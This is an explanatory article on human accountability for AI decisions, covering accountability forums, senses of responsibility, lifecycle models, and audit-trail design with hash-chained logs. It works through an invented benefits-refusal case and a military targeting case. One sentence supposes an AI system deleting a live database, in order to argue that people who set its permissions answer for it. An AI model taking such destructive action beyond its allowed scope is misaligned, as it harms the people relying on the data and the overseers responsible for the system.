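# Human accountability for AI decisions: traceability across the lifecycle and the limits of attributing responsibility

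## Accountability, responsibility and traceability: what the words mean

Human accountability for AI decisions is the principle that people and organisations, not machines, must answer for what an AI system does. It applies to software that scores loan applications or benefit claims, reads medical scans, filters job candidates or proposes military targets. Many people contribute to each result by choosing the software's purpose, gathering data, testing, buying or installing the software, or acting on its output. Lawyers, philosophers, engineers and political scientists write about which of these people should answer for the result and how an outsider could find out what each of them did. They use the same few terms in different ways, so some of their disagreements are about what the words mean.

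An invented case helps show how the words differ. A city benefits office buys software that scores each claim for housing support by how likely the claimant is to be hiding income. The head of the office decides that any claim scoring above 0.8 will reach a caseworker with a recommendation to refuse, even though a pilot had shown that about one in ten of these recommendations was wrong. Caseworkers get four minutes per file. In March, Mr Odell's employer pays him a year's holiday pay in a single deposit, as his contract provides. A data engineer at the software company had written a rule that counts every payroll deposit as an ordinary month's wage. Mr Odell therefore looks like a well-paid man who has declared almost nothing, and his claim scores 0.91. A caseworker follows the recommendation to refuse. Mr Odell loses his housing support, and two months later he loses his flat.

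### The system and its lifecycle

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an agreement among mostly wealthy states that they last revised in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. In the benefits office that covers the scoring software and little else. An AI-enabled system is larger. It has at least one AI component, and it includes the people, data, other software and procedures which that component needs in order to work. Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, a policy note on military uses, compare it to an aircraft, which in their view takes in the designers, manufacturers, regulators, maintainers and pilots, because it could not operate without them. By the same reasoning the 0.8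 threshold and the four minutes per file belong to the system that refused Mr Odell. (Usage varies: Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, reserve "AI-enabled" for systems built with machine learning, whose makers never write out in full how the system is to reach its goal.)

The lifecycle is the series of stages an AI system passes through. The OECD lists planning and design, collecting and processing data, building or adapting a model, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement, and notes that projects often return to earlier stages. Assaad and Hepworth use four stages: plan, design, develop and deploy. On either list, people in two organisations made the decisions that led to Mr Odell losing his flat, and they made them at different stages.

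### Accountability: who owes an account, and to whom

Much of the writing on accountability for algorithms borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht University. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

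Suppose Mr Odell appeals to a tribunal. The head of the office must first explain what happened to the claim, which procedure the office followed, and why it thought that procedure reasonable. The tribunal then asks questions, such as why the figure was 0.8 and what the pilot found. It reaches a judgment, which may lead to consequences such as an order to pay or a disciplinary case. Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include possible consequences, since some consider reporting, justifying and debating enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone.

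The tribunal is only one forum. Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), each with its own standards. An auditor could therefore approve the office's spending while the tribunal condemns its treatment of claimants.

This narrow definition excludes much of what people ordinarily call accountability. If the office publishes its scoring rules on a website, it is being transparent, but no particular body has to examine the rules. If it consults tenants' groups before buying the software, that is participation, whereas accountability, for Bovens, concerns past conduct. The definition also excludes accountability as a trait of character. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a separate article by Bovens, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a standard for judging how officials behave, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement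 through which a forum can hold them to account. A conscientious office that answers to nobody is accountable only in the first sense.

Writers who applied the scheme to algorithms have placed the injured person differently. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that anyone harmed by blameworthy action is almost always a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) instead treats the public as a third party that stands in a relation to both the actors (developers and operators) and the forum (regulators), often through the courts. The office owes Mr Odell an explanation directly on the first view, but on the second he may have to persuade a regulator or a judge to get one.

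### Four ways of being responsible

"The caseworker is responsible" can mean several things. Porter and colleagues start from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and let each part vary. The actor may be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The occurrence may be an output of the software, something a person or institution decided, did or failed to do, or a consequence in the world. In the benefits case, the 0.91 is an output, the refusal is the caseworker's decision, and the loss of the flat is a consequence. For "is responsible for", they use four senses of "responsible" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

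**Causal responsibility** means only that A was *a* cause of O, not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether A's contribution was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for O. The holiday pay, the engineer's rule, the threshold and the caseworker's signature made up such a set. If any one had been missing, the others would not have produced the refusal. So the employer is also causally responsible for the refusal, even though it paid wages correctly.

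**Role responsibility** covers the tasks and the moral and legal duties that come with a position. It is mostly forward-looking, and an organisation can assign it badly. Porter and colleagues say a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. For example, reviewing a fraud recommendation in four minutes without seeing the bank records is hardly achievable.

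**Legal liability** means that an actor can be punished or required to compensate others, under conditions that vary by branch of law. For instance, an employer can owe compensation for a wrong an employee committed.

**Moral responsibility** has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, an occurrence is attributable to A when A caused it with enough control and knowledge that it is reasonable to ask A for reasons. In the stronger form, A deserves blame, but only if A also fell short of a moral duty or a general standard of care. Porter and colleagues call the stronger form "moral accountability". The term overlaps awkwardly with accountability to a forum, because a person can deserve blame even if nobody voices it.

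Applied to the refusal, the four senses come apart:

| Actor | Causal | Role | Legal | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Yes | None towards the claim | No | No |
| Data engineer | Yes | Task of reading income correctly | Possibly, or the software company instead | Depends on what the engineer could have foreseen |
| Caseworker | Yes | Task of reviewing the recommendation | Possibly, though the office is likelier to pay | Doubtful, given four minutes and no bank records |
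| Head of the office | Yes | Duty to run a fair procedure | Possibly | Strong case: knew the error rate |
| Benefits office | Yes | Legal duty to decide claims properly | Likely, if a court finds a breach | Yes, through the people who run it |
| Scoring software | Yes | A task, but no duties | No | No |

Porter and colleagues stress that causing a harm is necessary for both liability and moral attribution, but not sufficient for either. People easily forget this. The paper reports that NHS England advises patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all, because it is associated with blame. That advice seems to have a serious drawback, since an investigator who cannot list causes cannot say much about prevention. The claim that liability requires causation also fits some branches of law better than others. An employer held liable for an employee's wrong, for example, may have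 contributed little to it beyond employing the person.

### Traceability and its neighbours

The tribunal can fill in such a table only if the office and the software company wrote down the relevant information. A system is traceable when its records let someone follow an outcome back to the data, components and human decisions behind it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and to link them to the responsible parties. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) also covers purpose, requiring records that establish how a system worked, how people created it and what they wanted it for.

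Engineers often use "traceability" in a narrower sense. The software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), defines it as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between things such as requirements, system elements and tests. The benefits software would be highly traceable by this definition if its records linked each score to a model version and each model version to its test results. But those links lead only to software. To trace a score to a person, the records must also show who wrote the income rule, who chose 0.8, and what that person had read beforehand.

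Even then, the trail only shows how things are connected. Azarang distinguishes provenance (where something came from) and traceability (how things relate) from what he calls justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time warranted moving a system to its next stage. Only a check of justifiability can show that the evidence was insufficient. A perfect record of the benefits office would link the launch to the pilot report, but in Bovens's scheme the forum would still have to judge whether that report justified the launch.

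Three other words sit close to traceability, and people often use them as if they were the same.

Transparency is the availability of information about a system. The US standards institute NIST holds in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) that accountability presupposes transparency. The software company could publish its entire source code and still keep no log of which version scored Mr Odell. The system would then be transparent in one respect, but nobody could trace the score he cares about to a particular version. Transparency and traceability overlap, since NIST counts information about who made deployment decisions as part of transparency.

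Explainability concerns how a system arrives at its outputs. An analysis tool might show that the March deposit raised the score more than anything else, without showing who had decided to read deposits that way. Conversely, good records can identify the engineer even if no one can explain how the model weighs its thousands of inputs. The European Commission's expert group on AI relied on this difference. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) recounts that the group's guidelines call for other measures, such as traceability and auditability, where technical limits rule out an explanation of an output.

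Auditability means that a system, and the processes of building and running it, can be systematically and independently evaluated against set standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes traceable data and decisions among the requirements, and argues that a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable. Auditors also need access and a standard to judge against. If a software company keeps a complete log on its own server and closes it to outsiders, the company can trace what the system did, but no one else can audit it.

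### Records without an answer, and answers without records

Suppose the benefits office keeps perfect records, with a time and a name for every deposit, rule change, approval and click. When Mr Odell complains, the office replies that the score came from the software company, and the company replies that it sells scores and the office makes the decisions. The tribunal's statute covers refusals by officials but not the tools they use, and no regulator has power over either organisation's part in the matter. Anyone with access to the records could trace the refusal in an afternoon, but nobody has to explain it. *Accountability Capture* (2025) concludes from Bovens's model that record-keeping supports accountability where the records help an actor give an account to a forum. The OECD also treats traceability as a means to accountability. Its *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* says that those who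 develop, deploy or operate AI systems should be accountable for the systems' proper functioning and "to this end" should ensure traceability.

In another version of the case, the forum exists but the records do not. The company retrains its model every week and overwrites the old one, and nobody logs which rules were in force in March. The head of the office appears before the city council, accepts responsibility, pays Mr Odell and resigns. This meets every element of Bovens's relation, and he describes ministers and directors answering for a whole organisation in much this way. But the council cannot get a good explanation. It never learns about the holiday pay, the rule stays in the software, and the next claimant with an unusual deposit gets the same letter.

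### Why the software does not answer for itself

No one in either version proposes to discipline the software, which reflects the human-centred premise that only people and organisations can answer for an AI-enabled system. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI*, a British teaching guide, demands that humans answer for the parts they play across design, development and deployment, in a continuous chain of human responsibility. Assaad and Hepworth include the premise in their definition of responsible AI, which requires traceable and accountable actions and counts only human decisions and actions.

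According to Porter and colleagues, no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so it can have no legal duties or liability. Most philosophers also deny that AI systems are moral agents, variously on the grounds that they lack sentience, consciousness, understanding or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Organisations can be held responsible because the law already treats them as persons and because the human members behind their actions can choose.

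Bovens's definition suggests a more practical reason, which does not depend on what machines are. A current language model could write Mr Odell a fluent explanation of why he was refused and answer the tribunal's questions. Making software face consequences is harder, because if the tribunal orders the office to switch it off, the office and the company bear the loss.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose a solution to this difficulty. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign when useful, and they cite ships as a precedent. Because shipowners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies, maritime law lets a claimant sue the vessel itself, and a court can seize and sell it. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. If it does harm, a court could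 take its operating funds or "arrest" its software.

The proposal is strongest when no responsible person can be found. In the benefits case, however, two identifiable organisations are behind the score, and legal status for the software would mainly give them something else to blame. The ship is also a weaker precedent than it first appears, because seizing it puts pressure on an owner who stands to lose property. Seizing an ownerless agent would put pressure on no one. The victim might recover some money, which is worth having, but no one would come forward to justify the decision to build the agent and let it run.

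## Who decides what at each stage of an AI system's life

The people who decide to build an AI system are often not the ones who approve its use, which may happen years later. Lifecycle models put such decisions in order so that an organisation can name the person responsible for each. In May 2025, Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, and Hepworth, who directs the Australian Army's office for robotic and autonomous systems, published a simple model for military use. It applies their definition of responsible AI, which requires people's actions to be "traceable and accountable across the system's lifecycle".

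### Four stages and three recurring activities

In this model, an organisation first plans a system by deciding its scope and objectives. It then designs the system by specifying requirements, functions and interfaces. Development covers building and testing, and deployment covers use and maintenance for the rest of the system's life.

At every stage, people check which laws, regulations and policies apply, consider who needs what training and how people and machines will work together, and assess risks. This work changes as the project advances. The risk assessment, for instance, starts as a forecast and gains detail about each vehicle or sensor during design. During development, the team revises its estimates of how likely and how severe each risk is. Deployment calls for separate assessments of the specific environments where the system will operate.

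Three activities at each of four stages make twelve tasks. For each task, the organisation must assign "a person or persons" as responsible and document the assignment. It must also keep logs and records of key decisions. Allowing "persons" is a weakness, because an organisation could comply by naming a committee, and an investigator would still have to find out which member had pressed for what.

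### A worked example: the commander's system

Assaad and Hepworth apply the model to command and control, the work of directing forces in the field. A commander has uncrewed aircraft, uncrewed ground vehicles and crewed platforms, linked by software that looks for threats and proposes responses. When part of the network reports a possible threat, other machines and human team members cross-check it before the commander receives an assessment. The commander then verifies the threat, with a legal review led by people, and decides whether to act. If the commander makes no decision, the system takes no further action.

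The policy note describes tasks in detail but names few roles apart from the commander. The table shows one plausible way to fill them.

| Stage | A consequential decision | Who might answer for it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | What the system may never do without the commander | Senior officer sponsoring the project | Statement of the system's limits, with a first risk assessment |
| Design | What counts as cross-checking a threat | Lead systems engineer | Interface requirements and the reasons for them |
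| Develop | Whether the linked system is fit for use once each vehicle has passed its own tests | Head of testing | Results for each vehicle and for the whole, including trials with commanders |
| Deploy | Whether to act against a particular threat | Commander | Log of the reports, the legal review and the authorisation |

Suppose the commander authorises a strike on what turns out to be a farm truck. The log shows that a drone and a ground vehicle both reported a rocket launcher, so the commander had the two required confirmations. The design records show that both machines run the same image-recognition software, which made the same mistake twice. The engineer had required two vehicles to agree but had not required their identifications to be independent, and the testers had tried the vehicles one at a time. An inquiry that looked only at the commander would have missed the engineer's and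 testers' decisions. Assaad and Hepworth warn of this type of failure, in which a platform may work alone but fail within a larger system, and they ask for testing at both levels.

However, their model has no forum in Bovens's sense. An organisation that follows it will record who is responsible, but the model does not specify who may question that person or what consequences may follow. The army in this example therefore has traceability but, so far, no accountability. Assaad has since warned of this danger with Dorsey and two other co-authors in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, an article for a blog on international law. They write that a framework which lists stages without meaningful oversight "may create the appearance of responsible governance" while constraining very little.

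### What the simpler model leaves out

Assaad and Hepworth adapted their model from IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a white paper on defence systems from the standards association of an international engineering body. The white paper divides the lifecycle more finely. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommended practices from a Danish-led research project, uses the same division and lists its nine stages:

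1. Decisions taken before anyone develops the system
2. Research and development
3. Procurement, or buying the system
4. Testing, including checks that the system meets its specification and its users' needs
5. Training people and fitting the system to them
6. Political and strategic questions
7. Command at the level of a whole operation
8. Use in the field
9. Review, after which the organisation reuses the system or retires it

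Reducing the nine stages to four makes the model easier to use, but procurement no longer has its own stage, even though buying is the most important decision for many organisations. The benefits office that refused Mr Odell, for example, bought a product, chose a threshold and allowed four minutes per file, but developed no software. Political considerations and retirement also lose their own stages, and training becomes one of the activities that recur throughout. Assaad and Hepworth kept three of the five recurring activities in the IEEE framework.

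Assaad and Hepworth also took out ethics. The IEEE framework had people evaluate ethical concerns alongside law and policy, but they replaced "ethical" with "regulatory" and "concerns" with "requirements". They consider ethics too broad and subjective to define in a technical model, though they accept that responsible military AI as a whole needs it. An auditor can check compliance with a regulation more easily than with a value, but some of the decisions that most need someone to answer for them break no rule. If no regulation set a maximum error rate for the benefits software, nobody following the four-stage model would have to sign a statement that one wrong recommendation in ten was acceptable.

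A technical scheme can include the question of whether to build a system at all. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes a database that describes each autonomous capability of a weapon. In its sample entry for facial recognition, designers are to ask why anyone should build the system and whether there is a need to target people instead of facilities.

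### "It always comes back to humans"

In an article for The Conversation that Asia Times republished, Assaad draws a broader conclusion from the idea of a lifecycle. She was responding to Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, who had told the United Nations Security Council that AI cannot be held accountable. Assaad considers this correct but superfluous. Her argument has roughly five steps:

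1. Nobody can hold an inanimate object accountable. People do not ask whether a landmine was at fault. When the Australian government used an automated system to calculate welfare debts, in the scandal known as Robodebt, the misconduct was the government's.
2. People design, develop, acquire and deploy every AI system, and they make conscious decisions at each stage.
3. The characteristics of a deployed system, including its faults, are therefore a product of cumulative human decisions.
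4. Those decisions form a chain of responsibility with clear points for intervention. Armed forces add a command hierarchy, in which the people who choose to use a targeting system are the ones making decisions about life and death.
5. Responsibility for decisions made with AI therefore always sits with humans.

AI systems are often described as if they made decisions on their own. The Jerusalem Post, for example, describes autonomous weapons as able to "decide to execute the lethal action without human involvement". *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) traces this to two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers apply the word to a system that carries out operations without a prompt at each step. Moral philosophers since Kant have used it for a rational being's capacity to act on moral principles it has reflected on and accepted, which no current AI system has. When a company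 attributes a failure to its system's autonomous behaviour, the explanation sounds complete but identifies nobody responsible. Yet if an AI system deletes a live database, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. Medsker and Virmani use "accountability vacuum" for the condition in which AI systems' capacity to act outpaces the means of attributing responsibility and repairing harm.

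Official definitions of AI have also come to refer less to human design and goal-setting, according to *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026). The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision cut both phrases. The European Union's AI Act restored the reference to design in 2024, but in July 2026 a UN scientific panel omitted both design and objectives, describing AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". These changes are suggestive, but they do not show that anyone escaped scrutiny as a result. The OECD still assigns accountability to the people and organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI. Salvaggio also acknowledges that the UN panel elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

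Even if people shaped everything about a system, it does not follow from Assaad's steps that some identifiable person answers for what it does. Shaping an outcome amounts to causal responsibility. Mr Odell's employer had that kind of responsibility for the refusal because it paid his holiday money, but it paid correctly and owes nobody an account of the refusal.

People can also jointly produce a property that none of them chose. Assaad and Hepworth themselves stress that complex systems have emergent properties, which arise from interactions between components and do not exist in any component alone. Conn and colleagues add that an error in one component can set off others, and that cause and effect are hard to determine because the dependencies are not always direct or linear. In the farm truck example, requiring two vehicles to agree and testing each vehicle carefully each look sensible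 on their own. Calling the strike a product of cumulative human decisions would be accurate but of little use to an investigator. Medsker and Virmani, who share Assaad's aim of bringing human choices back into view, concede that no individual fully controls how such systems act, and that a failure can be "everyone's and no one's".

Assaad's own comparisons illustrate the gap. A landmine may kill a farmer decades after a war, when nobody can find out who laid it. People don't blame the mine, but they can't hold anyone responsible for the death either. In the Robodebt case, responsibility fell on a government. Institutions can be held to account, but that is different from identifying a chain of people who each had a clear chance to intervene.

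Conn and colleagues borrow a "chain of responsibility" model that gives everyone who interacts with a system a primary duty to take reasonable steps to keep their own activities safe. After an incident, investigators examine the entire lifecycle to find who breached this duty and at what point. Conn and colleagues compare this to aviation, where an inquiry into a mid-air collision may find that the primary failure happened long before the flight.

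With such a duty, investigators can move from finding that people shaped an outcome to finding that a particular person fell short. But the duty, the records and the power to investigate exist only where someone has set them up beforehand. techUK (2026), a trade association for British technology companies, makes the same point when it calls accountability "a design property". Assaad's "always" is therefore better read as a demand on institutions than as a fact about machines. Even a well-organised inquiry could conclude that everyone took reasonable care. Whether anyone would then deserve blame depends on how much control and foresight blame requires.

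### The case for starting early

If a fault can enter at any stage, it makes little sense to concentrate scrutiny on the last person to touch the system. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) argue that organisations have to provide for human agency from before development begins until the review that follows use, not only at the end of the targeting process. Dorsey and colleagues explain that the beginning matters so much because, long before anyone writes code, an organisation decides whether to have the system at all, what its goals are, how much risk to accept and how to divide the work between people and machines. By the time a lawyer or an ethics board sees a finished product, the organisation has made many of these choices implicitly, and reversing them is expensive.

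Bode (2026) gave a related reason at a UN meeting on military AI in Geneva. An operator may have the final say over a target and still lack the time, information or mental capacity to judge it, which Bode calls nominal control. Mr Odell's caseworker was in the same position, with four minutes and no bank records. Telling the caseworker to be more careful would have done little good, because the office had set the working conditions before the file arrived.

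The AutoPractices Project, which Bode leads, offers some evidence that practitioners agree. Its team gathered views from 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields through surveys, interviews and workshops. The resulting list contains eleven practices for the period before development, more than for any other stage. Some participants thought the project's definition of human agency was mainly about the moment of use, but most of their responses concerned early stages.

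This is expert opinion, however, and it does not show that systems governed from the start cause less harm. The publications also share contributors. Assaad co-wrote the four-stage model, the chain-of-responsibility proposal and the article with Dorsey, and she took part in the AutoPractices Project. Conn belongs to that project's research team. Agreement between these publications is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The argument about the caseworker's four minutes is more persuasive than the tally of practices, because readers can see how an early decision limited a later one.

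### When the stages will not stay in order

In practice, one stage does not always end before the next begins, and the IEEE framework acknowledges that many of its stages may overlap. Dorsey and colleagues found that they disagreed among themselves about what a lifecycle is. Engineers usually mean a linear series of phases with some cycles inside them, while lawyers and social scientists often mean a recursive process in which technology, institutions, norms and professional habits keep changing one another. Dorsey and colleagues recommend keeping both meanings in use.

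Returning to an earlier stage does not by itself make it impossible to assign responsibility. A team that goes back to design after a failed test makes another design decision, which it can record with a new date and the name of whoever made it. But this requires a separate record for each decision instead of one for each stage. If the army in the example kept a single entry for design, a later engineer's change would be recorded under the first engineer's signature.

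Updates after deployment cause more difficulty. Assaad and Hepworth treat them as maintenance, and include recertifying a model to catch data drift, which occurs when the world changes until the training data no longer describe it well. They admit that software maintenance is hard to forecast. Retraining can alter a system's behaviour as much as the original development did, so calling it maintenance risks giving it too little scrutiny. The AutoPractices Project recommends reviewing and retesting systems after updates, and adding safeguards where a system learns online, meaning that it keeps adjusting itself to the data it encounters in use. Nobody approves each of these adjustments, so responsibility attaches to the broader decision to let the system learn, which may have included limits on how far it could change. The person who made that decision may have had only a vague idea of what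 the system would become.

General-purpose models are the hardest case because their developers cannot list every objective at the planning stage. A company that trains a large language model does not know whether a customer will use it to tutor children or to sort intelligence reports. Weapons can have similar origins. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, observes that autonomous weapons emerge from civilian AI frameworks. *Principles into Practice*, a discussion tool for British defence project teams, notes that different digital systems may require different lifecycles under British defence guidance.

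A defender of lifecycle models can reply that a general-purpose model has two lifecycles. The provider plans, builds and tests the model, and the deployer starts a new planning stage when it chooses the model for a job. Since the deployer picks the purpose, it can answer for whether the model suits that purpose. The database that Conn and colleagues propose would help, because developers of a weapon would have to update a capability's entry whenever its intended use changed. Their sample entry for facial recognition lists the misuse of civilian technology, such as phone-unlocking software, among the risks.

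The reply works well for choices of purpose and less well for hidden faults. A deployer cannot inspect training data that the provider keeps secret, and the provider can truthfully say that nobody told it how the model would be used. An investigator therefore needs both the provider's records of how the model was built and the deployer's records of why it was used.

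## What a traceable system has to record

Software teams usually keep records that help them repair faults and repeat experiments, but a tribunal needs different ones. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* starts from that need and argues that records of how people built a system and how it operated must connect to the decisions behind it and the goals of those who govern it. On this view, no single list of records suits every system. An organisation has to work out what a tribunal or similar body could reasonably ask, and have people record the answers while they still know them.

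Kroll drew requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world and matched them to existing tools. He found gaps between what traceability requires and what practitioners have available. Engineering standards are also demanding. Azarang cites a technical report that defines traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". To meet that definition, the benefits software would need a record of why its income rule treats every payroll deposit as a month's wage, not just of who wrote the rule and when. Azarang observes that in practice organisations approximate traceability with ticket numbers, build numbers and consistent identifiers.

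### Which record helps with which question

The table lists eight kinds of record, with an entry that each might contain in Mr Odell's case.

| Record | Question it helps to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Where did the data come from, and what happened to it on the way? | March deposit, converted into a monthly wage |
| Model and software versions | What exactly was running? | Model 4.2 with income rule 17 |
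| Test results | What did people know about errors before launch? | Pilot: about one recommendation in ten wrong |
| Reasons for design choices | Why did they build it this way? | Engineer's note on payroll deposits |
| Approvals and waivers | Who allowed it, and on what conditions? | Head of the office approves 0.8 |
| Run-time logs | What did the system do in this case? | Score of 0.91, recommendation to refuse |
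| Human interventions | What did a person do with the output? | Caseworker accepts after four minutes |
| Later updates | What has changed since? | Rule 18 replaces rule 17 in May |

Records of data provenance have to show how the data changed as well as where it came from. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal prepared for the Council of Europe, calls for accessible records of how people collected, used and altered data at every stage up to deployment. Mr Odell's bank, for example, reported the deposit correctly, and the error arose when the software converted it.

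The model's version number identifies only part of what is running in a product built on a language model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators would need the standing instructions given to the model, the settings that control how long and varied its answers are, the product catalogue it consulted, and the switches that determined which customers saw which version. The paper calls for enough detail to show whether a configuration change could explain a change in results, but not for a record of every minor setting.

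The paper also records human decisions in the same log as technical events. These decisions include approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a standard control for a limited time or purpose) and attestations, such as a signed statement that testing is complete. Each entry names the person who decided and gives the rationale, the scope, any conditions and the evidence consulted. An industry could go further and require an approval entry before any deployment, which would make the record much harder to forget.

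It is easy to keep poor records of human intervention. A click on "accept" shows that someone was at the screen, but not how closely they read the output. In another of the paper's invented cases, a hospital investigates missed follow-up appointments after doctors began using software that drafts their visit notes. The hospital wants to know how often doctors accepted a draft with hardly any editing, because that rate gives some indication of how closely they read. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for US national-security agencies, also calls for logs of user behavior, as well as of development, testing and operation.

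The record has to include updates because investigators usually test the software after the decision, when it may have changed. If the company corrected its income rule in May, someone who tested the software in June would see Mr Odell's claim score low and might conclude that the caseworker had acted strangely. The US Government Accountability Office asks organisations to document what their monitoring found and what they did about it, according to *From Principles to Practice* (2024).

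### One refusal, traced backwards

Suppose Mr Odell appeals in June and the tribunal appoints an investigator. With good records, she can proceed like this:

1. She opens the office's case file. A named caseworker opened the claim at 10:14 on 30 March and accepted the recommendation to refuse at 10:18. The file contains a reference number for the score.
2. She gives that number to the software company and finds the matching entry in its run-time log. It lists the score of 0.91, model 4.2, income rule 17 and the location of the stored input.
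3. She compares the input with Mr Odell's payslip. The payslip shows a year's holiday pay. The processed data lists the same sum as his ordinary monthly wage.
4. She looks up the history of rule 17 and finds the data engineer who wrote it, with a note: "Treat all payroll deposits as wages. Exceptions rare, revisit later." Nobody revisited it.
5. She has the company rerun the old model with the holiday pay spread over twelve months. The score falls to 0.34.
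6. She returns to the office's records to find out why 0.91 led to a recommendation to refuse. The settings history shows a threshold of 0.8, which an IT technician entered on 14 January.
7. She finds the approval that the technician was carrying out. The head of the office signed it on 12 January for all housing claims, citing the pilot report and giving as the reason that 0.8 would keep the workload within the staff available.

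The tribunal can now ask the engineer why the rule had no exception for holiday pay, and ask the head of the office why one wrong recommendation in ten was acceptable. The difference between steps 6 and 7 is easy to overlook, but an ordinary settings history would have led the tribunal to the technician, who typed the number and had no say in choosing it.

A gap in the records can change who seems to be at fault. If the case file lacked only the score's reference number, the investigator could not tell which entry in the software company's log was Mr Odell's. The company scored 6,000 claims in one overnight batch, 41 of them at 0.91, and had replaced claimants' names with its own numbering to protect their privacy. She would therefore never reach the holiday pay or the engineer's rule, but she could still follow the office's records to the threshold and the person who approved it. The tribunal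 would hear a detailed case against the head of the office and none against the software company, although both organisations kept careful logs.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes a set of shared identifiers that every organisation in the chain includes in its log entries. A company that will not open its log can still provide a signed reference to a particular entry, with a few details that are safe to share, such as the model version. Its customers can then record that reference when they make a decision, before anyone has a reason to dispute the decision. When an AI agent makes the request, the entry also needs to identify the agent and whoever it acts for. Azarang points to a NIST security control with a similar aim, which calls for tracing actions to the entity "on whose behalf the action is being taken".

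### Making alterations visible

After the complaint, someone at the office might be tempted to replace the head's name on the January approval with a deputy's. Engineers cannot always prevent such an edit, but they can make it detectable.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint. The same data always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. The open-source library that accompanies *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* uses a standard function called SHA-256 and links each entry in the log to the one before it:

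fingerprint of entry *n* = SHA-256(contents of entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in its place. To check the log, an auditor recomputes every fingerprint in order and compares it with the stored one. If someone has replaced the head's name in entry 50, that entry's recomputed fingerprint no longer matches, and the check reports where the mismatch is.

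Someone who controls the whole file can alter entry 50, recompute the chain from there, and still pass the check. They can also delete the last hundred entries, because what remains is still a valid chain. The paper claims that replaying the chain confirms nobody has truncated the log, but that holds only if an outsider knows where the log should end. The paper also suggests depositing fingerprints with an external timestamping service or a neutral party, which is necessary to address these weaknesses. If the office sends its latest fingerprint to the city auditor every Friday, it cannot rewrite January's entries in June without contradicting the fingerprints the auditor already holds.

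Digital signatures add evidence of who wrote an entry. The writer signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This check shows only which key was used, so if the head of the office shares a login with two assistants, it cannot show which of the three approved the threshold.

All of this protects the integrity of a log, meaning that nobody has changed its entries since they were recorded, but it doesn't ensure that the entries are true or complete. The head could write "I have read the pilot report" without having opened it, and the chain would preserve the false statement. If the company's sales manager warned the head by telephone that 0.8 was too low, and neither of them wrote it down, no check will reveal the omission. The paper describes a verified timeline as complete only "relative to the stored log".

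A false entry in a tamper-evident record is still of some use to a forum. The head has made a definite statement on a known date and cannot later change it undetected to suit the evidence, so the tribunal can test it against emails, witnesses and the download history of the pilot report.

The paper's library shows that a small amount of code can capture such events, but not that investigators reach better answers with them. The paper leaves to future research how auditors would use the trails and whether the trails would change anyone's behaviour.

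### What the EU's AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act makes some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems, a category that includes software for deciding who receives public benefits. Article 12 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Those contents include the identity of the people who verified a match.

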